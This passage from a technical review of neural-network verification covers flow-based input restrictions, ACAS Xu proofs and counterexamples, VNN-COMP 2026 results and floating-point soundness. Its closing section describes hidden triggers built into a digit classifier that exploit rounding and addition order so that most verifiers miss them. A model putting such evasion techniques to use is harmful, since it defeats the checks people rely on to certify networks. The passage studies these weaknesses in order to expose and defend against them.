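Even in the densest 1%, Abu Zaid and colleagues found that solvers tend to pick extreme latent points, which the flow often turns into images unlike the training data. The geometry of the L1 ball explains why. With 100 latent variables, ‖z‖₁ is about 100 for a random point, and UDL(0.01) has a radius of about 78. The ball therefore includes a point with one coordinate equal to 78 and all others equal to 0. This point is denser than almost 99% of random points, yet the chance that any coordinate of a random point reaches 78 is about 10⁻³². The flow has had no training data anywhere near it. (These figures are a separate calculation.)

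The measured steps also become harder to interpret. Going from the 1% set to the 99% set increases the radius only from 78 to 125, but multiplies the volume by about 10²⁰.

Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore tried a base distribution in which ‖z‖₁ follows a lognormal distribution whatever the number of variables. With this base, the radius of UDL(0.01) is 31% of the median ‖z‖₁, compared with 78% for the Laplace base, so the corners of the ball are less extreme. But UDL(0.99) reaches 3.2 times the median instead of 1.25 times, so the problem may get worse for large q. The 2026 robustness experiment also used a lognormal base.

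For that version, Abu Zaid and colleagues tested how well the flow matched real digits. The values of ‖z‖₁ for images of 0 fitted the intended distribution, so each level set should contain about the right share of the data. But the directions of the latent points did not fit, so parts of the ball contain no real digits. They conclude that the level sets probably include some OOD images. An UNSAT answer is still valid, since it covers these images as well as the plausible ones, but a counterexample may still be one of them and therefore meaningless.

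### High density for unfamiliar images

The method assumes that implausible images have low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that this assumption can fail badly. They measured density in bits per pixel value, where fewer bits mean higher density. A flow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave 3.46 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs but 2.39 for images of house numbers, which were not in its training data. Images of one uniform colour had the highest density, at 0.59 bits. A flow trained on images of clothing gave 2.96 bits for clothing and 1.83 for handwritten digits.

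Such images would lie inside even a small level set. Raising q doesn't gradually bring them in, because they are there from the start.

VeriFlow's constant Jacobian determinant does not prevent this. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow with the same property, and house numbers still had the higher density. Their explanation is that the two collections have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. By their approximate analysis, a Laplace base would not help. In the 100-variable example, an unfamiliar image with latent coordinates half as large as usual would have a ‖z‖₁ of about 50, well inside the radius of 78 for the densest 1%.

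Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the problem to what flows learn. A flow gives an image high density if it can predict some pixels from others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in any structured image, so a flow trained on clothing can also predict the pixels of a digit without learning what the image shows.

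Better training alone may not solve this. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use an identity for the average log-density that a model M gives to familiar data P, minus the average it gives to unfamiliar data Q:

KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P).

KL measures how poorly the model fits each kind of data, and the entropy H measures how varied the data are. Even if M fits P perfectly, so that KL(P‖M) = 0, the result can be negative when the unfamiliar data are much less varied. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025) also warns that perfect density estimation cannot guarantee good anomaly detection.

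Density also depends on how the data are encoded. If a brightness x is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, no value is denser than another. But if the file stores y = x² instead, the density of y is 1/(2√y), so the densest 10% are the darkest pixels, although the scenes are the same. A level set for images could therefore change if the camera software used a different brightness curve.

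The effect is not universal. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 photographs than to its training data. Handwritten digits are simple images too, so VeriFlow's digit flows may rank fewer unfamiliar photographs above their training data than a CIFAR-10 flow would. But *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in newer flows for speech synthesis.

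One remedy is to train the flow on features from another network instead of on pixels. *On Uniformly Scaling Flows* (Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues, 2025) does this to detect product defects, using flows that, like VeriFlow's, have a constant Jacobian determinant. In one detector, switching to such a flow raised the average AUC for spotting defective images from 72.5% to 90.8%, though the gains in two others were small or absent. In verification, however, a level set in feature space may contain combinations of features that no image produces, and the verifier would need a way to exclude them.

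### What the restriction removes

Restricting the search removes some meaningless alarms, but it can also miss real failures on unfamiliar inputs. If a driving system's training data contain few night scenes, the flow may assign those scenes low density and leave them outside UDL(0.99). The proof could then hold even if the classifier failed on every night scene. The excluded 1% is measured on the training distribution, so after a shift in conditions, most of the inputs the system receives could lie outside the set.

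The flow may exclude inputs for reasons that have little to do with their content. Kim and Yoon added random noise to house numbers and measured how well density then separated them from CIFAR-10 photographs. The AUC was close to 0 without noise and close to 100% with noise of standard deviation about 0.01, because the noise had lowered the density of the house numbers below that of the photographs. A slightly noisier camera might therefore push ordinary scenes out of a level set that still contains uniformly grey images.

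An engineer can reduce this risk by querying the full range of pixel values first. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds for all of them and no flow is necessary. If the answer is SAT or the verifier runs out of time, the engineer can search within UDL(q) for more realistic counterexamples. An UNSAT answer there does not cover inputs outside that set, so any counterexamples from the first query still need a separate explanation.

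Another approach is to weight rare inputs by their probability instead of excluding them. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a network's output is safe, given a distribution of inputs. A rare failure therefore still lowers the computed probability slightly. But the bounds hold only for the stated distribution, so a change in the input distribution can invalidate them even if every input stays inside the same set.

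## Aircraft networks checked against written rules over whole operating ranges

Generators and flow models are needed because nobody can describe realistic photographs by giving a range for each pixel. Some networks avoid this problem because their inputs are physical quantities, such as distance and speed, whose ranges engineers know. Experts can also write down what these networks should output. The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, a prototype that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision.

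### A table compressed into 45 networks

The designers of ACAS Xu computed the best advice in advance for a large grid of possible encounters and stored it in a table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). A set of 45 networks trained to reproduce the table needs less than 3 megabytes.

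Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the intruder
- the direction of the intruder, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the aircraft's own speed
- the intruder's speed

Two further quantities determine which network to use: the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which has nine possible values, and the previous advice, which has five. Every network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

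In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) use the training ranges as the operating range. Distances go up to 60,760 feet, the aircraft's own speed ranges from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and the intruder's from 0 to 1,200, and the angles can take any value. One query extends to 62,000 feet, slightly beyond the training range. The table has entries only at grid points, while a verifier also covers everything between them. Most of these inputs are new only in that they lie between training points, but they include even the rarest encounters.

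### Ten rules and what Reluplex found

Katz and colleagues wrote ten rules for these networks and checked them with Reluplex. Rule 3 has this precondition, with angles in radians:

- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- direction of the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06
- relative heading of the intruder at least 3.10
- own speed at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second

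The intruder is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft at high speed, so the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The postcondition is therefore that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four scores.

| Rule | Requirement | Result in 2017 | Hours for settled queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 41 networks proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
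| 2 | Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder ahead, moving away but slower: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 proved | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 50 |
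| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 violated | 11 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 proved | 28 |
| 10 | Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 proved | 5.5 |

Reluplex proved 130 of the 171 queries, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on five. The settled queries took about ten days of computing. On eight simpler test queries with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers solved three.

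The counterexample to rule 8 confirmed a discrepancy between the network and the table that had already appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The violations of rule 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the rule had not allowed for the networks' strong tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample may therefore reveal a fault in the rule instead of the network.

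*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) computed a lower bound on the share of the input domain, by volume, where a network violates a rule, rather than only finding single counterexamples. For rule 2 on one of the networks, that share is at least 2.35%. This figure doesn't measure the share of actual flights in which the network would violate the rule.

Most of the rules cover only a small part of the operating range. By a separate calculation, rule 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of that range's volume, and rule 8 to about 0.1%. Only rule 7 covers every distance, angle and speed, and Reluplex timed out on it. Volume is a crude measure, since a head-on encounter matters more than most others. But even if all ten rules hold, they leave the networks' advice unchecked in most situations.

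### The same rules in 2026

The annual verifier competition uses a slightly larger set of 186 queries, in which the first four rules apply to all 45 networks. In 2026 each query had a time limit of 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved all 186, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Rule 7 is among the solved queries.

The first 45 queries check rule 1 on each network. PyRAT proved each in about one to three seconds, whereas Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours per query on the 41 it could prove. Some of the speedup comes from newer hardware, including graphics processors. The networks are still not trivial to verify, since SuperSimple, the basic tool that computes bounds without branching, solved only 92 of the 186 queries.

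Some of the 47 counterexamples may be harmless. Katz and colleagues did not apply rule 3 to three networks, which handle encounters where the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute and no turn has yet been advised. "Clear of conflict" can be good advice in that situation, even if the intruder is straight ahead. The competition includes these networks because its purpose is to test verifiers.

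### Why correct advice does not guarantee a safe flight

Each of the ten rules concerns a single output of a network. Whether two aircraft collide also depends on how they move and on the advice the networks give in the following seconds, which may differ.

Rule 3 illustrates the gap. The two aircraft approach each other at a speed of at least about 1,940 feet per second, so they cover the remaining 1,800 feet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision, which the system is meant to prevent, occurs when aircraft at the same altitude come within 500 feet of each other. If the aircraft in rule 3 are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whatever the network advises. These figures come from a separate calculation. All 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested satisfy the rule, but the useful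 decision should have come much earlier.

Closed-loop verification addresses this by combining the network with equations for the aircraft's motion, as in the proof for the taxiing aircraft. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports such proofs for two simplified systems, HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. Both are openly available and modelled on early versions of the real systems. Bak and Tran describe a proof for HorizontalCAS that held each aircraft to one fixed speed and still took 227 processor hours.

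### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran attempted a closed-loop proof for the 45 ACAS Xu networks at all speeds in the operating range. They assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows the advice exactly and immediately. These assumptions favour the system, so if it is unsafe under them, it is also unsafe in general.

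Their method rounds the positions, headings and speeds to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so a computer can run it on each relevant one instead of reasoning about its ReLUs. The search works backwards:

1. Divide all near mid-air collisions into small cells. The first attempt had 1,267,200 of them.
2. For each cell, use the equations of motion to compute every state that could have led to it one second earlier.
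3. Run the networks on the rounded versions of these states, and keep only the states in which the network would have given the advice that leads to the cell.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. In the latter case, the search has found a complete path from a normal starting point to a near mid-air collision.

Because rounding changes the system, Bak and Tran replayed each path with the original networks. If the collision disappeared, they repeated the search with a finer grid.

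The search usually found a real near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one, a slow aircraft is told to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it can't get out of the way in time. This may be a limitation of the system's range more than of the networks. In a second case, which is harder to excuse, a faster intruder approaches from behind, and the system turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away from it. In a third, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, as the intruder's direction passes from −π to π. These values represent the same physical direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

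Earlier evaluations of ACAS Xu relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a simulation of this size 100 times for each of two situations, drawing the starting conditions uniformly from the operating range.

| | Aircraft at the same altitude | Aircraft losing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average unsafe runs per 1.5 million | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in an unsafe simulation, feet per second | 452 | 343 |
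| Highest own speed in an unsafe case found by the backward search, feet per second | 882 | 964 |

In the second situation, most batches of 1.5 million simulations would have contained no failures. In the simulations, only slow aircraft appeared to be at risk, but the backward search showed that faster ones were too. Neither method shows how often such encounters occur in real traffic, because the search doesn't measure frequency and the simulations sampled speeds and directions uniformly, unlike real traffic.

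Bak and Tran proved safety for a restricted range, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The proof applies only to the version with rounded inputs, so an operator would have to add the rounding to the real system. The networks would then behave like a large lookup table again, but would still need far less memory than the original table.

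The proof also checks for collisions only once per second. Two aircraft that approach each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in about 0.4 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. Bak and Tran acknowledge this simplification and describe a standard fix, which enlarges the sets to account for the time between checks.

### The 2026 closed-loop competition

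A separate annual competition covers closed-loop verification. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results for four tools on 12 problems, which include VerticalCAS but not the full ACAS Xu. VerticalCAS advises the pilot to climb or descend, using nine networks with three inputs and 100 ReLUs each.

In the VerticalCAS problem, the aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and is descending towards it. The vertical distance between them must stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. After each piece of advice, the pilot can often choose among three accelerations. The tools covered only the cases where the pilot always chooses the middle one or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder.

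| Initial descent, feet per second | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | Proved | Proved |
| 22.5 | Proved | Violated |
| 25.5 | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 | Violated | Violated |

CORA and CROWN-Reach agreed on all eight results, and JuliaReach confirmed the four for the middle acceleration. Each of these results took at most 0.4 seconds.

The violations reveal little about the networks. At 28.5 feet per second, the aircraft comes within 100 feet of the intruder's altitude after two seconds even with the strongest upward acceleration the problem allows, so no advice could have satisfied the rule. At 25.5, the same is true if it starts 129 feet above the intruder. These results come from a separate calculation using the published equations. At that point, the aircraft are also still more than 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation, so the violations are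 not near mid-air collisions. As with rule 2 of ACAS Xu, the specification needs checking as well as the network.

Another problem is a version of Cartpole in which the controller must bring the cart and pole almost to rest within eight seconds. CORA proved this, but only after shrinking the range of each starting value to 40% of the original, which leaves about 2.6% of the starting volume. Sasaki and colleagues report that frequent control steps make the problem difficult, because the overestimate of the states the system can reach may grow with each step. None of the networks in the competition has more than 1,000 neurons, and the set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025.

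### Predicting the remaining life of a component

Written rules can also apply to networks with more inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed three convolutional networks to the verifier competition. They predict how long a mechanical component, such as a bearing or a pump, will keep working, based on 400 to 800 measurements taken by several sensors over a series of time steps. Airlines could use the predictions to service parts when the parts need it instead of at fixed intervals.

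Ladner and colleagues describe three kinds of property. The first two hold around measurements from a test set:

- Robustness limits how much the prediction may change when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity requires the prediction to move in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%. For example, a sign of greater wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- An "if-then" property states that if the inputs lie in given ranges, the predicted life must lie in a given range.

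Robustness queries allow larger changes than those for images, but to at most 4% of the inputs. If-then properties are the closest to the ACAS Xu rules. They don't depend on a recorded example, so engineers can write them for combinations of measurements missing from the data set. Seven tools solved all 62 queries in 2026, with 45 proofs and 17 counterexamples. The published results don't separate the three kinds of property, so they don't show how many of the proofs cover whole ranges.

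### Why camera images are harder

ACAS Xu has only five inputs, so halving the range of every input once produces 32 boxes. For an image classifier with 150,528 inputs in the same competition, it would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ boxes. Bak and Tran's method depends especially on having few inputs, because it has to run the networks on individual points of a grid.

The inputs also have a physical meaning. Nearly every combination of distance, direction, heading and speed describes an encounter that could happen, so a pilot can judge a counterexample. By contrast, almost every point in a box of pixel values is noise. The Collins networks fall between these two cases. Each measurement has a known range, but a box of several hundred measurements probably includes sequences that no real component would produce, like the impossible histories in the Aurora queries.

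Physical inputs also make rules easier to write. An expert can state what an aircraft should do if an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead, but can't write a similar rule for the brightness of the 5,000th pixel. ACAS Xu also had a table that gave the intended advice at every grid point, and no such table exists for photographs.

These advantages depend on another system supplying the five numbers correctly. If a drone estimated the intruder's distance and direction from a camera image, the proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would still hold for the estimated values, but those values might not match the real encounter. Verifying that the vision system estimated them correctly would again require a description of the images it might receive.

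## The 2026 verifier competition: how large, how fast and how trustworthy

The proofs described so far involve small networks, narrow input ranges or only a few inputs. The annual verifier competition, VNN-COMP, shows how general these limits are by running many tools on the same queries. In 2026 the two best tools solved over 90% of the queries. But most of those queries cover much narrower ranges than a check on unfamiliar inputs needs, and the organisers can't fully confirm that the proofs are correct.

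### Rules and results

Researchers propose the benchmarks, which are sets of related queries that each have a time limit. Under the rules, the limits in one benchmark should total at most six hours. Each team picks one of three types of rented computer, which all cost the same. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the same type, which has one graphics processor.

Under the scoring rules Ladner and colleagues describe, a correct answer adds 10 points and a wrong one subtracts 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers. A timeout or an "unknown" scores zero. The organisers then rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points, which gives a benchmark of 12 queries the same weight as one of 1,080.

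The regular track had 3,373 queries in 24 benchmarks, each of which at least half of the participants had voted to include.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Share of all queries solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 93.8% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92.1% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79.4% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78.2% | 94 |
| Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 60.7% | 0 |
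| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 59.0% | 0 |
| CORA | 878 | 898 | 52.7% | 1 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 49.7% | 0 |
| ACT | 799 | 759 | 46.2% | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46.0% | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 40.9% | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 16.6% | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 7.5% | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries and Vibecheck 3,108. α,β-CROWN builds on research papers that go back to 2018, and it also won the competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent that wrote the program from their instructions. It combines known methods, such as optimised ReLU slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver that they think may be new. A competitive verifier therefore no longer takes a specialist team years to write. The two tools also seem to face similar limits. On the 200 queries about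 TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, α,β-CROWN left 23 unsolved and Vibecheck 22.

### Who chooses the queries

An engineer can't expect a verifier to solve 94% of queries about a new network, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the networks, input ranges and time limits knowing roughly what current tools can do. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks.

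Almost a third of the queries come from one benchmark, safeNLP, which tests whether small variations of a sentence change its class. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier examines only the small 128-ReLU classifier that takes those numbers as input. SuperSimple, the basic tool that never branches, solved 76% of these queries and 46% of all queries in the track.

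Some benchmark design choices make the competition harder. For one set of photographs, the proposers left out every image that plain CROWN could verify, and α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the rest. Another benchmark uses old networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unstable neurons. The overall share of solved queries therefore depends heavily on the mix of benchmarks.

The sizes and ranges are more informative:

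| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Input range | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| MetaRoom, indoor objects | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Camera movements of about 0.00001 metres or 0.00025 degrees | 99 of 100 |
| Traffic signs, weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | Every pixel, by up to 1 to 15 brightness steps | 36 of 45 |
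| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Every pixel, by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | The whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The whole bounded state space | 12 of 12 |

The wide ranges all belong to networks with few inputs. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters, but most are zero and it has only two inputs. The ranges for images are tiny. All 36 answers on traffic signs were counterexamples, so no tool proved any query there.

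MetaRoom tests whether a classifier still recognises an object after the camera moves slightly. Each range of movement extends 0.00001 metres (0.01 mm, about a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper) in both directions, so covering one metre along a single axis would take 50,000 ranges (own calculation). The queries also replace the real images with a box bounded by each pixel's lowest and highest values during the movement. This box includes images that no camera position would produce, and it grows as the movement gets larger.

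Checks on unfamiliar inputs need far wider input ranges. The Cartpole queries extended the cart's position from ±2.4 to ±10, and the addition queries multiplied every input range by 100. In the earlier fog example, one pixel changed by 0.21, more than 50 times the change allowed for the vision transformers.

All the networks in the competition are also tiny compared with current language models. Kimi K2, a language model released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Two benchmarks include transformers, the type of network used in language models. The networks in the vision transformer benchmark have two or three layers, at most 76,000 parameters and an accuracy of about 60% on ten classes of photographs. Those in the benchmark of generated car images have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs.

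### Queries that run out of time

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, measured how often α,β-CROWN fails when the queries are not chosen to suit it. He took six image classifiers trained with interval bounds to make them easier to verify, and checked the local robustness of each on 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

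| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Certified | Timed out | Possible range of certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5–36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6–35.9% |
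| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8–30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4–32.4% |

The last column, calculated separately, gives a range because anywhere from none to all of the timed-out images could be robust. The ranges in the first two rows overlap, so they don't show which network is robust on more images. The timeout rate is lower at the larger CIFAR-10 radius because the two radii were tested on different networks. Training for 8/255 made the proofs easier but cut accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

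Kaulen turned 60 of these queries, including 18 that had timed out, into a competition benchmark. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, with an average time limit of six minutes per query.

### Larger networks and new kinds of model

Memory is also a limit, because the usual tools keep a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing them between two processors. The first, tensor parallelism, splits both the weights and the coefficients. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. On deeper networks, it required them to use plain intervals for part of the computation, which made the bounds much looser.

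The second method stores half of each weight matrix on each of two processors and assembles the full matrix only while its layer is in use. Each processor then does the same arithmetic as a single processor would, so the bounds are identical. Peak memory fell by 34–39% on wide networks. Two processors using this method completed a proof for the larger of the two CIFAR-100 networks in the competition. During branch and bound, however, most of the memory holds the adjustable slopes for individual neurons, which the method does not divide between the processors. Extra memory also does not reduce the number of branches.

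Other work extends verification to new kinds of input. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, present a version of the NNV tool that handles video, three-dimensional medical scans and networks that operate on graphs, such as models of a power grid. It describes all of these with star sets, which have the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ, with linear constraints on the numbers αᵢ.

For a video, c is the original recording and each vᵢ is one way the frames may change. The tool can then use largely the same procedure for video as for single images.

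NNV3 can also let the weights vary, which covers the small errors from storing them with fewer digits. In one test on a digit classifier, every weight in one layer could shift by up to 0.2% of the layer's range, about the error from rounding to 8 bits. NNV3 proved that the label stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The computation is much slower when the weights in several layers, or in one wide layer, can vary.

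For networks too large for exact analysis, NNV3 has a probabilistic mode that runs the network on sampled inputs and uses conformal inference, a statistical method, to calculate a range that will contain the output with a chosen probability. This works for any architecture, and the time it needs depends only on how long the network takes to run. But the guarantee depends on future inputs coming from the same distribution as the samples, while an ordinary UNSAT answer does not.

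### Several networks in one query

A disagreement check involves two networks, but the competition's original query format, VNN-LIB 1.0, allowed only one. Users had to merge the networks into a single file, as Amir and colleagues did. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging because the verifier can't easily reuse results about one copy of a network for another, and because the merged file isn't the one that engineers will deploy.

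Version 2.0 allows several networks in one query, and constraints can relate the inputs and outputs of any of them. Suppose networks f and g each have one input and one output. Apart from a line for the version number, this query asks whether their outputs can differ by at least 2.5 on [0, 10]:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (isomorphic-to f)
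  (declare-input Z real [1])
  (declare-output W real [1]))
(assert (== X[0] Z[0]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 10.0))
(assert (or (>= (- Y[0] W[0]) 2.5)
            (>= (- W[0] Y[0]) 2.5)))
```

The first assertion gives both networks the same input, the next two set the input domain, and the last describes the disagreement. To compute a pairwise disagreement threshold (PDT), an engineer would repeat the query with different values in place of 2.5.

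The line "isomorphic-to f" declares that g has the same structure as f but may have different weights, as in a pool of networks that differ only in their random seeds. A similar declaration, "equal-to", is for comparing two uses of the same network, for example to check that its output rises when an input rises. Roy and colleagues expect such declarations to save a lot of computation because the verifier can share bounds between the networks. The savings may be smaller for networks trained from different seeds, since Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences between networks works best when their weights are similar.

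Four of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new format. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions, but the names and format indicate what each benchmark is for. One compares ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and another checks whether an ACAS Xu network's outputs move in one direction as an input changes. The third concerns adaptive cruise control, and the fourth concerns a network with several kinds of input. Each benchmark has 50 queries, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

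| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN: proved / counterexamples | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 / 4 | 34 / 4 | 40 / 0 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 / 16 | 32 / 17 | 32 / 17 |
| Smart turn, multimodal | 0 / 50 | 0 / 50 | – |

The first row is the closest to a disagreement check. If each query compares two ordinary ACAS Xu networks, it involves 600 ReLUs, while the joined networks of Amir and colleagues had between 60 and 160. Some of their queries took 12 hours or more. This suggests that disagreement checks are now practical for larger networks, though that depends on how wide the new benchmark's input ranges are.

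### Wrong answers and borderline cases

Because an UNSAT answer cannot be checked quickly, the organisers accept it as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same query.

The published counts of wrong answers combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are more serious because they can go unnoticed, whereas running the network once exposes an invalid counterexample. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug. Of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers, 86 were on safeNLP.

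The competition counted some UNSAT answers as correct even though the tool had not proved them. SobolBox only samples inputs, yet 204 of its UNSAT answers were accepted. On the benchmark of generated car images, it got credit for nine UNSAT answers, one more than any other tool.

The same problem appears on a larger scale with the vision transformers. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, and α,β-CROWN for 123. The benchmark's proposers had already removed most queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Its 77 additional proofs could be a real advance or errors, but the scoring counts them as correct.

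Rounding makes some counterexamples hard to judge. Suppose a network copies its input, the input lies in [0, 1], and the query is whether the output can reach 1.00005. The correct answer is UNSAT. Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance on all the constraints, so a tool that returned an input just above 1 could also be marked correct. Since 2026, the input must meet its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that answered UNSAT. In this example, both UNSAT and the input 1 would earn points.

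This seems to have happened in the cruise control benchmark, which had 50 queries. α,β-CROWN proved 34 and Vibecheck found counterexamples to 17. These add up to 51, so the two tools gave opposite answers on at least one query, and neither lost points.

### Exact proofs and computers that round

A more basic problem is that most verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while the deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it does the subtraction first. The order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs in a batch.

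Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a verifier that is sound in exact arithmetic can still be wrong about a deployed network, because the deployed network rounds. Interval arithmetic adds numbers in one order, and for some sums its range misses a result that a computer could produce by adding them in another order. Methods such as CROWN have the same weakness because they evaluate their final formulas with interval arithmetic. Using exact fractions in the verifier would not help, since the deployed network would still round. However, interval arithmetic is sound if the deployed computer always uses the same known order and precision and the verifier follows them.

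To show that the gap matters, they hid triggers in a digit classifier. Each trigger is a neuron whose weights form a sum like the one above, and an unexpected result changes the network's answers. In one version, accuracy on a graphics processor was 0.11% with one image at a time and 98.11% with ten. They then ran ten combinations of verifiers and settings on the altered networks.

| Hidden trigger | Combinations that missed it |
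|---|---|
| Precision of the numbers | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 10 of 10 |

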